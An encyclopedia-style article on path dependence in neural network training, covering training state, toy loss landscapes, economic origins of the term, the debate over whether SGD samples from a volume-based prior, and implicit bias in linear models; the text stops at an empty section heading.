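# Path dependence in deep learning: how the history of training shapes the network it produces

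## What it means for training to depend on its history

Path dependence in deep learning is the lasting influence of a neural network's training history on the finished network. That history is everything that happened in the training run, including the network's starting values, the data and their order, the settings, chance events, and any deliberate changes made along the way. Two runs that differ in most of these respects can still produce networks that do the same thing, but a single early difference can also produce networks that behave differently however long training lasts. It is an open question which outcome is typical of real networks, and the answer may depend on the kind of training and the aspect of the network being studied.

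### Weights, loss and the training step

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as an image or some text, as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds the results, and the last layer produces an output, such as a label for the image or a probability for each possible next word. The weights start out random, so at first the output is useless.

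Training changes a network's weights to improve its outputs. A loss function measures the error on a set of examples as a single number, which training usually lowers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD takes a small random batch of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss on that batch fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. A run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, often making more than one full pass, or epoch, through the data set.

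The random choices in a training run come from a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a stream of random-looking numbers. In practice, the seed mainly determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Engineers also save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during the run.

Researchers often picture training as movement across a landscape. Each possible setting of the weights is a point on a map, and the training loss there is the height of the ground. A network with a billion weights has a map with a billion dimensions, but researchers still speak of hills and valleys. Training moves downhill, and the sequence of points it passes through is its trajectory. Large networks can usually fit their training data in many different ways, so the landscape has many low places, and researchers cannot tell from a low final loss which one a run has reached.

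### What carries over from one step to the next

In its plainest form, one step of SGD computes new weights from the old weights and the current batch and uses nothing else. Practical training carries more along. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, commonly keeps running averages of past gradients, and the program must also know which examples it has yet to use in the current epoch. Put everything that the next step needs into one bundle, the full state:

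S = (weights, optimiser memory, position in the data, state of the random number generator).

Training is then the same map applied again and again, Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ).

Each training step depends only on the present state, so history affects a run only through what that state retains. Two runs that reach exactly the same full state by different routes will continue identically from there. An event early in a run matters at the end if and only if it changed the state and later steps did not undo the change.

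Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with probabilities. They say that training has memory when the distribution of the next weight change, given the current weights and the current batch, still depends on what came before. Once the full state is included, that dependence disappears by construction. Their survey finds five places where history can reside:

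- the optimiser's running averages, along with averages of the weights themselves over recent steps;
- the data pipeline, including the order of examples, schedules that move from easy to hard material, and the replay of old examples;
- the route through the loss landscape, which leaves no record except the weights it led to;
- stores outside the weights, such as the queue of earlier image features that some methods compare with new images;
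- companion systems that change during training, such as a "teacher" network that follows the main network as a slow-moving average.

Some of these stores lose their contents at a rate that is easy to calculate. Momentum in an optimiser keeps a velocity v and updates it with each new gradient g by the rule v ← βv + (1 − β)g. A gradient's share in v shrinks by the factor β at every step, so its half-life is log 0.5 / log β steps. For β = 0.9 that is about 7 steps, for 0.99 about 69, and for 0.999 about 693. A queue that holds K entries and receives B new ones per step replaces its contents in about K/B steps. In a run of a million steps, neither store can by itself retain information about an early event until the end. For the event to have a lasting effect through either store, it must change the weights before the store empties, and whether that change survives depends on the loss landscape.

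### Common continuation

A direct way to find out whether something survives is to give two different histories the same future. Take two runs that have reached states S and S′, with different weights and perhaps different optimiser memory. From that moment, train both on the same batches in the same order with the same settings and the same random numbers. Choose a property φ of the network, and a distance d that measures how far two networks differ in it. After T further steps the remaining difference is

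D(T) = d( φ(Fᵀ(S)), φ(Fᵀ(S′)) ),

where Fᵀ stands for T applications of the training step. If D(T) shrinks to zero as T grows, the shared training has removed the effect of the earlier difference on φ. If D(T) settles above zero, the process is path-dependent with respect to φ. Common continuation is a convenient name for the procedure.

A small example shows how a difference caused by batch order can fade. Suppose a network with one weight, w, trains on two batches, A with loss (w − 1)²/2 and B with loss (w + 1)²/2. Starting at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, training on A and then B gives w = −0.01, while B and then A gives w = +0.01. The order matters because the second gradient depends on where the first step left w. In general, for a small learning rate η, the two orders differ by about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where g is the gradient for each batch and H its curvature. If both runs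 then continue on the same sequence of batches, each step multiplies the gap by 0.9, and after a hundred steps it has shrunk from 0.02 to about half a millionth. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, states the general principle that history can matter at every moment and still not matter in the long run.

Real training runs are finite, however, and most lower the learning rate towards the end. If the learning rate in this example halves after every step, the movements become too small to close the gap, and about 81 per cent of it remains permanently. Whether a difference disappears therefore depends on the learning-rate schedule as well as the landscape, so experimenters have to report the length and learning rates of the common continuation.

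Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a laboratory version called Branch-and-Hold. The experimenter saves the full state at a chosen step, makes two copies, changes one thing in one copy (for instance, resets its momentum to zero) and trains both on the same recorded batches for a window of steps. The experimenter measures the copies at the end of this window and again at the end of training, and repeats the procedure over several seeds. After the window, the two copies may see their data in different orders, which makes the later measurement harder to interpret because even two untouched copies would then drift apart somewhat. A third, unaltered branch would show how much of the final distance comes from that drift alone.

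### A loss with two valleys

The simplest landscape in which the gap never closes has one weight and the loss L(w) = (w² − 1)². The loss is zero at w = +1 and at w = −1, with a hump of height 1 between them at w = 0. Its slope is 4w(w² − 1), so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 follows the rule

w ← w + 0.2 · w · (1 − w²).

A weight that starts at +0.1 moves to 0.120, 0.143, 0.172 and on towards +1. A weight that starts at −0.1 follows the mirror-image path to −1. Near the hump, each step multiplies w by about 1.2, so the two runs move apart. Near the bottom of either valley, each step multiplies the remaining distance to the bottom by about 0.6, so each run stays in its valley. Both runs follow the same rule throughout, but the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 2 and stays there.

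Whether this counts as path dependence depends on the property being compared. Both runs end with zero loss but different weights, so the weights are path-dependent and the final loss is not. Whether the function the network computes is path-dependent depends on how the network uses w. If the network multiplies its input x by w², both finished networks return x, and the difference in weights has no effect on the output. If the network instead multiplies x by w, and the loss depends only on the square of the output, one finished network returns x and the other returns −x, and no amount of further training on this loss would favour either. A claim of path dependence must therefore name the property, and deciding whether two real networks compute the same function requires measures of similarity that are themselves disputed.

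The effect of a push also depends on when it comes. A push of −0.2 at the start sends the run from +0.1 into the other valley. If the same push comes five steps later, when the weight has reached 0.244, it leaves the weight at 0.044, and the weight still moves back towards +1. The optimiser's memory can also decide the outcome while the weight is near the hump. Under a momentum rule that retains nine tenths of the velocity at each step, a run at rest at +0.1 ends at +1, but a run that passes through +0.1 while moving left at 0.2 per step ends at −1. The two runs have the same weight at that moment, but their full states differ because the full state includes velocity.

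### Origins in economics

The term "path dependence" comes from the study of technology and markets. The economic historian David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used it for sequences of change in which remote events, some of them accidents, have an important influence on the outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard, whose layout grew out of attempts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Touch typing developed around the layout later that decade. Typists learned it, employers bought machines to suit the typists, and rival makers adopted it just as better engineering was removing the original reason for it. David added that one story does not establish how much of the world works this way.

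A path-dependent outcome need not be bad. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, David later argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may keep to either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone joins it, and knowing the drivers' preferences does not help an observer predict which side that will be.

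Arthur also gave a test of whether a market is ergodic, by which he meant that two different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to market shares whose difference goes to zero. This is close to common continuation, except that in Arthur's test later chance events occur separately in each history, whereas in common continuation both histories have the same later events. Using the same later events is useful for neural networks because it separates differences that persist from the past from those that new randomness keeps producing.

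The standard mathematical illustration is the Pólya urn, which starts with one maroon and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. After four draws, the urn has gained between zero and four maroon balls, each number with probability one fifth. The possible counts are equally likely after any number of draws, so the long-run share of maroon can be anything between 0 and 1, with no value favoured. Within one run, though, the share settles down. The first draw raises the share of the drawn colour from a half to two thirds, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point.

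*Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studied urns in which the chance of adding a colour depends on its present share in a more complicated way. Self-reinforcing systems like these typically have several possible long-run structures, and early random fluctuations determine which one emerges, as in the two-valley loss.

Page points out that the contents of the simple urn depend on which draws occurred but not on their order. Three maroon draws followed by a brown one leave the same urn as a brown draw followed by three maroon ones, and both histories are equally probable. Similarly, whether a trained neural network depends on which examples it saw is a separate question from whether it depends on their order.

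The definition that AI researchers now discuss most comes from *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022), which defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Hebbar and Hubinger were interested in its implications for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. When path dependence is at its highest, what a network learns early varies from run to run and strongly affects the final network, and circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a particular task) persist once formed. When it is at its lowest, runs produce similar networks whatever they learned first, and later circuits often replace earlier ones altogether.

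Their post contains no experiments. It lists eight properties that might make up path dependence and presents the link between them as a hypothesis. Robert Kirk replied that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not, so it makes little sense to ask which kind of "world" we live in. Hubinger agreed that the answer probably varies between training processes.

### Spread, order, intervention and prediction

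Four of the properties called path dependence are worth separating because each requires a different experiment. Spread across seeds is how much the finished networks differ when only the seed changes. Sensitivity to data order is how much they differ when they start from the same weights and train on the same examples in a different order. Sensitivity to intervention is how much a deliberate change during training alters the result. Predictability is how well researchers can predict the network's final form by inspecting it halfway through training.

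A large spread in outcomes does not show that training depends on its history. Suppose a procedure discards its current weight at every step and draws a new one from a fixed distribution. Repeated runs end in different places, so the spread is large, but nothing that happened before the last step affects the result. The next step erases any intervention made halfway through, and the weight at the halfway point does not help predict the final weight. Common continuation detects this because two such runs, given the same random numbers, coincide after one step. Counting how often finished networks disagree is not enough to distinguish this procedure from the two-valley loss with random starts on both sides of the hump, where the sign of the weight at the first step determines the outcome.

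A lack of spread also doesn't imply that a run is hard to steer. If every seed starts the two-valley loss very close to +0.1, every run ends at +1, but an early push of −0.2 still sends any of them to −1. Commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's post argued over this case. One offered to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, since results replicate so well. Another replied with an online demonstration in which a small network, 500 neurons wide, learns to separate two classes of points. Ordinary training produced one boundary between the classes. Training with an L1 penalty, which discourages large weights, produced a second. About a hundred steps with the penalty followed by ordinary training produced a third, which was still there after 5,000 more steps.

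The demonstration is a few pictures from one toy problem, so it shows that such steering can happen but not how common it is. The accompanying argument is more general. Suppose only one random start in 10¹⁵ leads to some unusual result. Picking out that result takes about 50 bits of selection (2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵), which a simple intervention can easily supply. The first commenter accepted this but still declined to call it path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference among the histories that ordinary training produces. The remaining disagreement was about which histories to compare, so a claim about path dependence has to name the set of histories as well as the property.

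Performance at the time of an intervention is a poor guide to its effect. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot with three reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from reward by trial and error. They then briefly raised the learning rate by a large amount. All three algorithms had reached comparable scores beforehand, but training collapsed and did not recover under PPO, while it continued stably under SAC and TD3. A collapse is a cruder outcome than a lasting choice between two good solutions, but the experiment shows that systems with similar scores can differ in their sensitivity to an intervention.

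Predicting a run's outcome from its state halfway through training can fail even when all runs end in the same place. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a case in which some runs develop a component C and others a component D, each apparently permanent, until a component E appears late in training and destroys both. Anyone who examined these networks halfway through would find two distinct kinds and expect two kinds at the end. But all the runs end alike, so the result is easy to predict from another finished run. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that consistency over time within a run might trade off against consistency between runs, but they leave the question open.

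Researchers hold three competing views of how much real training depends on its history. The first is that history makes little difference, and the finished network is in effect a draw from a fixed distribution over solutions. The second is that history determines which solution training reaches, because what a network learns early changes what it can easily learn later. The third is that history matters at certain stages, when a small difference can decide the outcome, and hardly at all at other times. These views differ on four questions: what should count as the same network, how early in training the outcome is fixed, how much identically configured runs differ in behaviour, and whether later training erases the effects of earlier training.

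## The view that training samples from a fixed prior

A network with a million weights has far more weight settings than distinct behaviours, at least on any finite set of inputs. Many settings therefore compute the same function, and some functions have many more settings than others. Suppose that nearly all the settings that fit a given training set compute one of a few similar functions. Almost any procedure that finds a fit will then end at one of those few, and the starting weights and the order of the data will make little difference. On this view, the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) and the data fix the odds of each outcome before training begins, and SGD samples an outcome according to those odds. The network's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training more likely to reach one solution than others that fit equally well, would then come from the untrained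 network and not from the path training takes.

### Volume in weight space

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, state the view in terms of three probabilities. All three rest on the parameter-function map, which assigns to each weight setting θ the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. Draw θ from the distribution that supplies the starting weights. The probability that the network computes f is the prior,

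P(f) = Pr(f_θ = f).

This is the share of weight space that f occupies, weighted by the probability of starting in each region. Researchers often call it the volume of f.

Now take a training set S and throw away every draw that gets any example in S wrong. The share of the remaining draws that compute f is the Bayesian posterior,

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the combined prior probability of all functions that fit S. The data eliminate functions but do not change the relative odds of the survivors. If f was a thousand times as probable as g beforehand and both fit, f is still a thousand times as probable. The third quantity, P_SGD(f|S), is the probability that a run of SGD from random starting weights ends at f. The view holds that P_SGD(f|S) is close to P_B(f|S).

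A network with a single weight w shows how the three are related. It labels an input x positive if x is at least w, and negative otherwise. The starting weight is drawn uniformly from 0 to 20. The only training example is the input 10, labeled positive, and the test inputs are 6 and 9. Three functions with unequal volumes fit the example. The last two columns of the table show where gradient descent ends if the loss is w − 10 for w above 10 and zero below, so that each step lowers w by the learning rate until the network labels the example correctly.

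| Weight | Labels for 6, 9, 10 | Prior | Posterior | Learning rate 10 | Learning rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | +, +, + | 30% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 6 to 9 | −, +, + | 15% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 9 to 10 | −, −, + | 5% | 10% | 10% | 55% |
| 10 to 20 | −, −, − | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a learning rate of 10, one step moves all the runs that start above 10 to points spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the outcome matches the posterior exactly. With a learning rate of 1, the same runs move down in small steps and stop just below 10, so training finds the function with the smallest volume more than half the time. Whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume therefore depends on how the optimiser moves, and for real networks this can only be determined by experiment.

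### Why simple functions have more volume

For real networks the prior is extremely uneven. A result from algorithmic information theory limits how probable a complicated function can be. If K(f) is the length of the shortest program that produces f, and K̃(f) is a computable approximation to it, then for a broad class of maps

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound does not force the prior to be uneven, since a uniform prior also satisfies it. It implies that if some functions do have very large volumes, they must be simple ones. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier experiments, by Valle-Pérez and others in 2018, in which random networks showed this pattern.

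The perceptron, a single-layer network, gives some intuition. With random weights and no constant term, every possible number of positive labels is exactly equally likely. Only one function labels every input negative, while a great many label half the inputs positive. That one function is as probable as all the even splits combined, so it is far more probable than any single even split.

This simplicity bias fades in deep networks with tanh units (a smooth S-shaped response) if the starting weights are spread widely enough. The bias helps a network generalise (do well on inputs outside the training set) only if the rule behind the data is simple.

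### Up to a million training runs

Mingard and colleagues measured P_SGD by training between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks for each setting and counting how often each function appeared. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd digits using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each run stopped after the first epoch with no training errors. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to all of 100 further images. This definition allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data.

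The posterior can't feasibly be estimated here by throwing away bad draws, because almost no random network gets 10,000 images right, so Mingard and colleagues used a Gaussian process instead. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, and standard formulas give the distribution for the test images once the training labels are known. They drew a million functions from that distribution.

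The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under each method, and the two probabilities for each function were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The correlation also appeared with several other optimisers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews.

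A factor of ten is tiny compared with a range of thirty orders of magnitude, so the experiment is good evidence about why training avoids the countless functions that fit the training images and fail on the test images. But a factor of ten is large when predicting a single run, because a function with a posterior probability of 2 per cent might appear in 0.2 per cent of runs or in 20 per cent.

Mingard and colleagues call such discrepancies second-order effects, and some of them matter in practice. With the optimiser Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14 per cent. Adam and Adagrad produced very similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably.

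The agreement also depends on a strongly uneven posterior. When the experimenters randomised 20 per cent of the training labels, average error was 13.4 per cent for the trained networks and 5.8 per cent for the Gaussian process. Only 24.3 per cent of the training runs ended at functions that also appeared in the posterior sample, though these functions made up 99.3 per cent of that sample. With clean labels, the correlation tightened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

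All of these tasks had two classes and at most 100 test images, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. Later critics object more to the use of a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks. The trained networks were finite and still followed the prediction, so this objection does not explain away the match. But the match does not show how randomly drawn finite networks would behave if they happened to fit the data.

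### Guess and check

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) studied that question in finite networks in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that generalise badly. They showed that bad solutions exist in a toy case, using a "poisoned" loss to train a network that fitted 11 training examples but got five test examples wrong. Ordinary SGD did not find such solutions. To test whether SGD was the reason, they replaced it with methods that use no gradients. The simplest was guess and check, which draws random weights until a network happens to fit every training example. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

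Guess and check samples from the posterior exactly, but the number of tries it needs grows rapidly with the number of training examples. A coin-flipping classifier fits 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, therefore used at most 32 training examples when they repeated the comparison, and they found a flaw in the original experiment. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which is an unusually wide range. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient are close to zero as soon as every label is right, and SGD effectively stops there.

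With that starting distribution and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8 per cent. With a standard starting scale, SGD rose to 96.3 per cent while guess and check barely changed. In these networks, rescaling a layer's weights changes the size of the outputs but not the labels, so every function's volume stays the same. The posterior was therefore the same at both scales, but SGD's results were very different, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training simply samples from the posterior.

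Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Widening them improved the results of SGD but did little for guess and check, and the chance that a random network fitted the data stayed the same, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made the results of guess and check worse, while those of SGD either worsened or did not change, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They add that greater depth may well help when there is more data.

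*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about width and depth in a simpler setting, matrix factorisation. The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* of low rank (few independent rows) from a limited number of measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. The model is a product of d weight matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₁, with an optional nonlinear function between them. Its width k is the size of the inner matrices. Test loss measures the error on directions that the training measurements leave undetermined.

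Their first theorem concerns width. For activations with σ(−a) = −σ(a), such as tanh or no activation at all, and any fixed thresholds ε and ε′,

Pr(test loss < ε′ | training loss < ε) − Pr(test loss < ε′) → 0 as k → ∞.

In a very wide model, guess and check generalises no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. The entries of W become independent normal variables, so fitting the training measurements gives no information about the other directions. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small starting weights succeeds in one such case, with two layers and no activation, so guess and check is provably worse than gradient descent there.

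The second theorem concerns the network's depth, d. It assumes no activation function, a target of rank one and suitably normalised random weights. Under these assumptions, the probability that a network with training loss below ε has test loss above a constant multiple of ε is at most of order 1/d. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep network drawn from the prior already tends to resemble the target in rank.

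The inputs probably explain why Mingard and colleagues' wide networks perform well despite the width theorem. In matrix factorisation, each column of W is the network's output for an input that has no overlap with any of the others, and a wide network of this kind treats such inputs as unrelated. Images of digits overlap heavily, so a random network tends to give similar images the same label. The theorems also have limits. The first keeps the training threshold fixed as the width grows, so guess and check might still work with a stricter threshold at each width. The two theorems also use different priors.

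### Estimating volumes too small to sample

Other researchers have estimated volumes without guessing at random until a network fits the data. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used a counting method from statistical physics on a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among networks with no training errors, the most common kind had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

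Scherlis and Belrose (2025) study larger models in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a trained network, move its weights in random directions, and record how far they can go before its outputs change by more than a small amount. They use these distances to estimate the volume of the region around the network where its outputs stay nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate the chance of randomly drawing a network in that region at about one in 10^360,000,000.

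Scherlis and Belrose also trained image classifiers with a poisoned loss that made them generalise badly. These ended in smaller regions than normal classifiers, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although they had been in larger ones for much of training. The estimates of region size are probably too low, since random directions tend to miss those in which a region extends farthest, and Scherlis and Belrose do not know by how much. The region around a finished network also differs from the set of starting points from which SGD reaches it, and they suggest measuring that set as a more direct test.

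In the strong form of the hypothesis, training samples networks exactly from the Bayesian posterior. Scherlis and Belrose consider this "likely false" for real networks. SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions than in flat ones, so it does not settle into the posterior distribution even inside a single basin (a connected region of low loss). They propose a weaker form, which only requires that the chance of training ending in a given basin be proportional to that basin's prior volume.

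By 2026 the direct tests seemed to conflict. Networks found by guess and check generalised clearly worse than those trained with SGD. But *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated volumes with methods from molecular dynamics and found the opposite. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), in many of the models Yang and colleagues studied, the most common networks with low training loss generalised as well as or better than networks trained with highly tuned SGD, though in one example the effect vanished once the network was wide enough. Pakman and colleagues noticed that Peleg and Hein had used very small training sets and Yang and colleagues much larger ones, so they tested sizes in between.

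### Counting networks with binary weights

To make counting feasible, Pakman and colleagues restricted every weight to +1 or −1. Their base model, a small convolutional network, has 75,958 weights, so it has 2^75,958 possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. There are too many settings to check one by one, so they estimated g with the Wang-Landau algorithm.

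1. Start with the same guess for g at every pair (A, Q), and with some random network.
2. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current guesses. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply the guess for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor greater than 1 (about 2.7 at first), which makes a return there less likely.
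5. When the walk has visited all the pairs about equally often, replace the factor by its square root and continue until it is almost exactly 1.

If the guesses were correct, step 3 would make the walk visit every pair equally often, including pairs so rare that random sampling would never find them. So when the walk visits all pairs equally often, the guesses have become proportional to the true counts. Several walkers covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally swapped networks. The slowest run took about 27 days.

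For each case, the resulting curve shows how many perfectly fitting networks have each level of test accuracy. Each curve peaks so sharply that a perfectly fitting network chosen at random will almost certainly have an accuracy near the peak. Pakman and colleagues compared the peak with the accuracy of gradient descent adapted to binary weights. The tasks had ten classes and used either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The table shows gradient descent's lead over the peak, in percentage points, when it computes each step from the whole training set.

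| Data and model | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

In the base model on MNIST, gradient descent's lead falls from 30.2 to 13.5 points, as random networks that fit the training data improve from 28.5 to 75.0 per cent accuracy and gradient descent improves from 58.7 to 88.5. The lead shrinks between 30 and 600 examples in all six rows, which helps reconcile the earlier studies, but it does not disappear in any row. The decline is not always steady. In the deeper MNIST model, the lead rises again from 8.3 to 12.6 points, although accuracy there varied by about five points between runs. When SGD used small batches, its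 lead increased slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases.

Measuring the gap in percentage points also exaggerates the trend, because the gap must shrink as both methods approach 100 per cent accuracy. In the base model on MNIST, with 30 training examples, a random network that fits the data makes 1.7 times as many test errors as one trained by gradient descent. With 600 examples it makes 2.2 times as many, so gradient descent's relative advantage grows. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

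With 10,000 examples, Mingard and colleagues' Gaussian process made slightly fewer errors than SGD, which is consistent with a lead that eventually disappears. But that comparison used two classes, ordinary weights and an approximate posterior, so it is not simply a later point on the same curve. Pakman and colleagues present their binary networks as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training.

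### From a fixed distribution to a forgotten history

Most of the dispute over volume concerns average accuracy, a coarse measure of whether two procedures choose the same functions. On 100 test images with two possible labels, 4,950 different functions make exactly two errors. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, an idealised form of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks. The kernel's average error was 1.69 per cent, close to SGD's 1.88, but it never produced the functions that accounted for about 34 per cent of SGD's probability.

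Networks with equal accuracy can also respond differently to further training. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common optimiser, on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock). Both kinds had mastered the task before they memorised some new, noisy data. Afterwards, the sampled networks still scored about 95 per cent on the original task, while the trained ones scored about 75 per cent.

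Even if P_SGD and P_B were identical for every function, individual runs could still differ. In the one-weight example, the posterior probabilities are 60, 30 and 10 per cent, so two independent runs compute the same function with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 and disagree more often than not. In the MNIST experiment, a few tens of functions shared most of the probability, so a second run could easily end at a different one. The differences are small in practice because all those functions make few errors.

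Even if the distribution of functions over many runs matched the view's prediction exactly, this would not show that the result of a run is independent of its starting point. The one-weight network with a learning rate of 10 reproduces the posterior exactly, but a run that starts at 3 stays at 3, and a run that starts at 17 moves to 7. The two resulting networks label the input 6 differently. Continuing both with identical training will never make them agree, because both have zero loss and so neither weight changes again. The learned function is therefore fully path-dependent.

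Mingard and colleagues offer two explanations for the match they found, which differ on this point. One comes from physics. Gradient descent with a suitable kind of random noise, known as Langevin dynamics, eventually explores the whole landscape and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, wherever it began. If real training behaved this way, the final network would not depend on its history, but Mingard and colleagues warn that this could take prohibitively long, and Scherlis and Belrose share that doubt.

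The other explanation is that functions with large volumes also tend to have large basins of attraction, so training reaches them from many starting points. Mingard and colleagues compare this to evolution, where a random search tends to find common structures first. They think this explanation may suit their experiments better, since they stopped each run as soon as the network fitted the data. In that case, the starting weights can decide the outcome of each run, and only the probability of each outcome across many runs is fixed.

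Those odds also apply only when training starts from fresh weights drawn from the usual distribution and keeps the same data and settings throughout. They do not cover interventions such as the temporary L1 penalty in the online demonstration.

One of Peleg and Hein's experiments comes closer to testing whether SGD forgets its starting point. They took networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data perfectly, and trained them further with SGD. Test accuracy improved in almost every case. As a group, the networks ended with accuracies and normalised losses not significantly different from those of networks trained with SGD from ordinary random weights, so their very unusual starting point had no visible lasting effect on these two measures. But Peleg and Hein compared the groups only as a whole, so networks that began from different guesses may still have disagreed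 about individual images.

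## The view that the route selects the solution

Different networks can fit the data equally well. On the view that the route selects the solution, the one that training produces depends on how the weights move: where they start, which directions the gradients can push them in, and which features grow first. Researchers use the term "implicit bias" for inductive bias that comes from this movement rather than from a term in the loss. The strongest case for the view begins with models so small that a short calculation gives the endpoint of training.

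### One example and a line of solutions

Suppose a linear regression model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with target 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits the example perfectly, so the solutions form a line. If r is the error w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 and the loss is r²/2, the gradient is r(1, 2), so gradient descent can only move the weights parallel to (1, 2).

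A run that starts at (0, 0) therefore meets the line at (1, 2), and a run that starts at (1, 0) meets it at (1.8, 1.6). Both networks have zero loss, but for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second 1.8. More training on the same example cannot remove this difference, because both gradients are zero.

The gap arises because training never changes 2w₁ − w₂. A step that adds c to w₁ adds 2c to w₂, so 2w₁ − w₂ stays at 0 in the first run and at 2 in the second. Quantities like this, which the starting weights determine and training doesn't change, are called conserved quantities. Each one preserves some information about the starting weights until the end of training.

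Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general rule for linear regression. The gradient on any batch is a weighted sum of the inputs in that batch, so training can only add multiples of the training inputs to the starting weights. Exactly one set of weights reachable this way fits all the examples, and it is the solution closest to the starting weights in Euclidean distance. A run that fits every example therefore ends at this solution whatever the learning rate, batch size or order of the data. These settings still matter if the run stops early, or if no weights fit all the examples and the latest batches keep moving the weights.

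The rule also depends on the optimiser. Gunasekar and colleagues studied natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient according to a local measure of distance. In one of their examples, the rescaling multiplies each weight's step by the weight itself. That example uses x = (1, 2), a target of 1, squared-error loss and starting weights of (1, 1). Infinitely small steps lead to (0.5, 0.25). A single step with a learning rate of 0.1 lands on (0.6, 0.2), which also has zero loss, so the learning rate permanently affects the result. Adam also rescales each weight's step separately, so the rule for plain gradient descent does not automatically apply to it.

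### Swapping two steps

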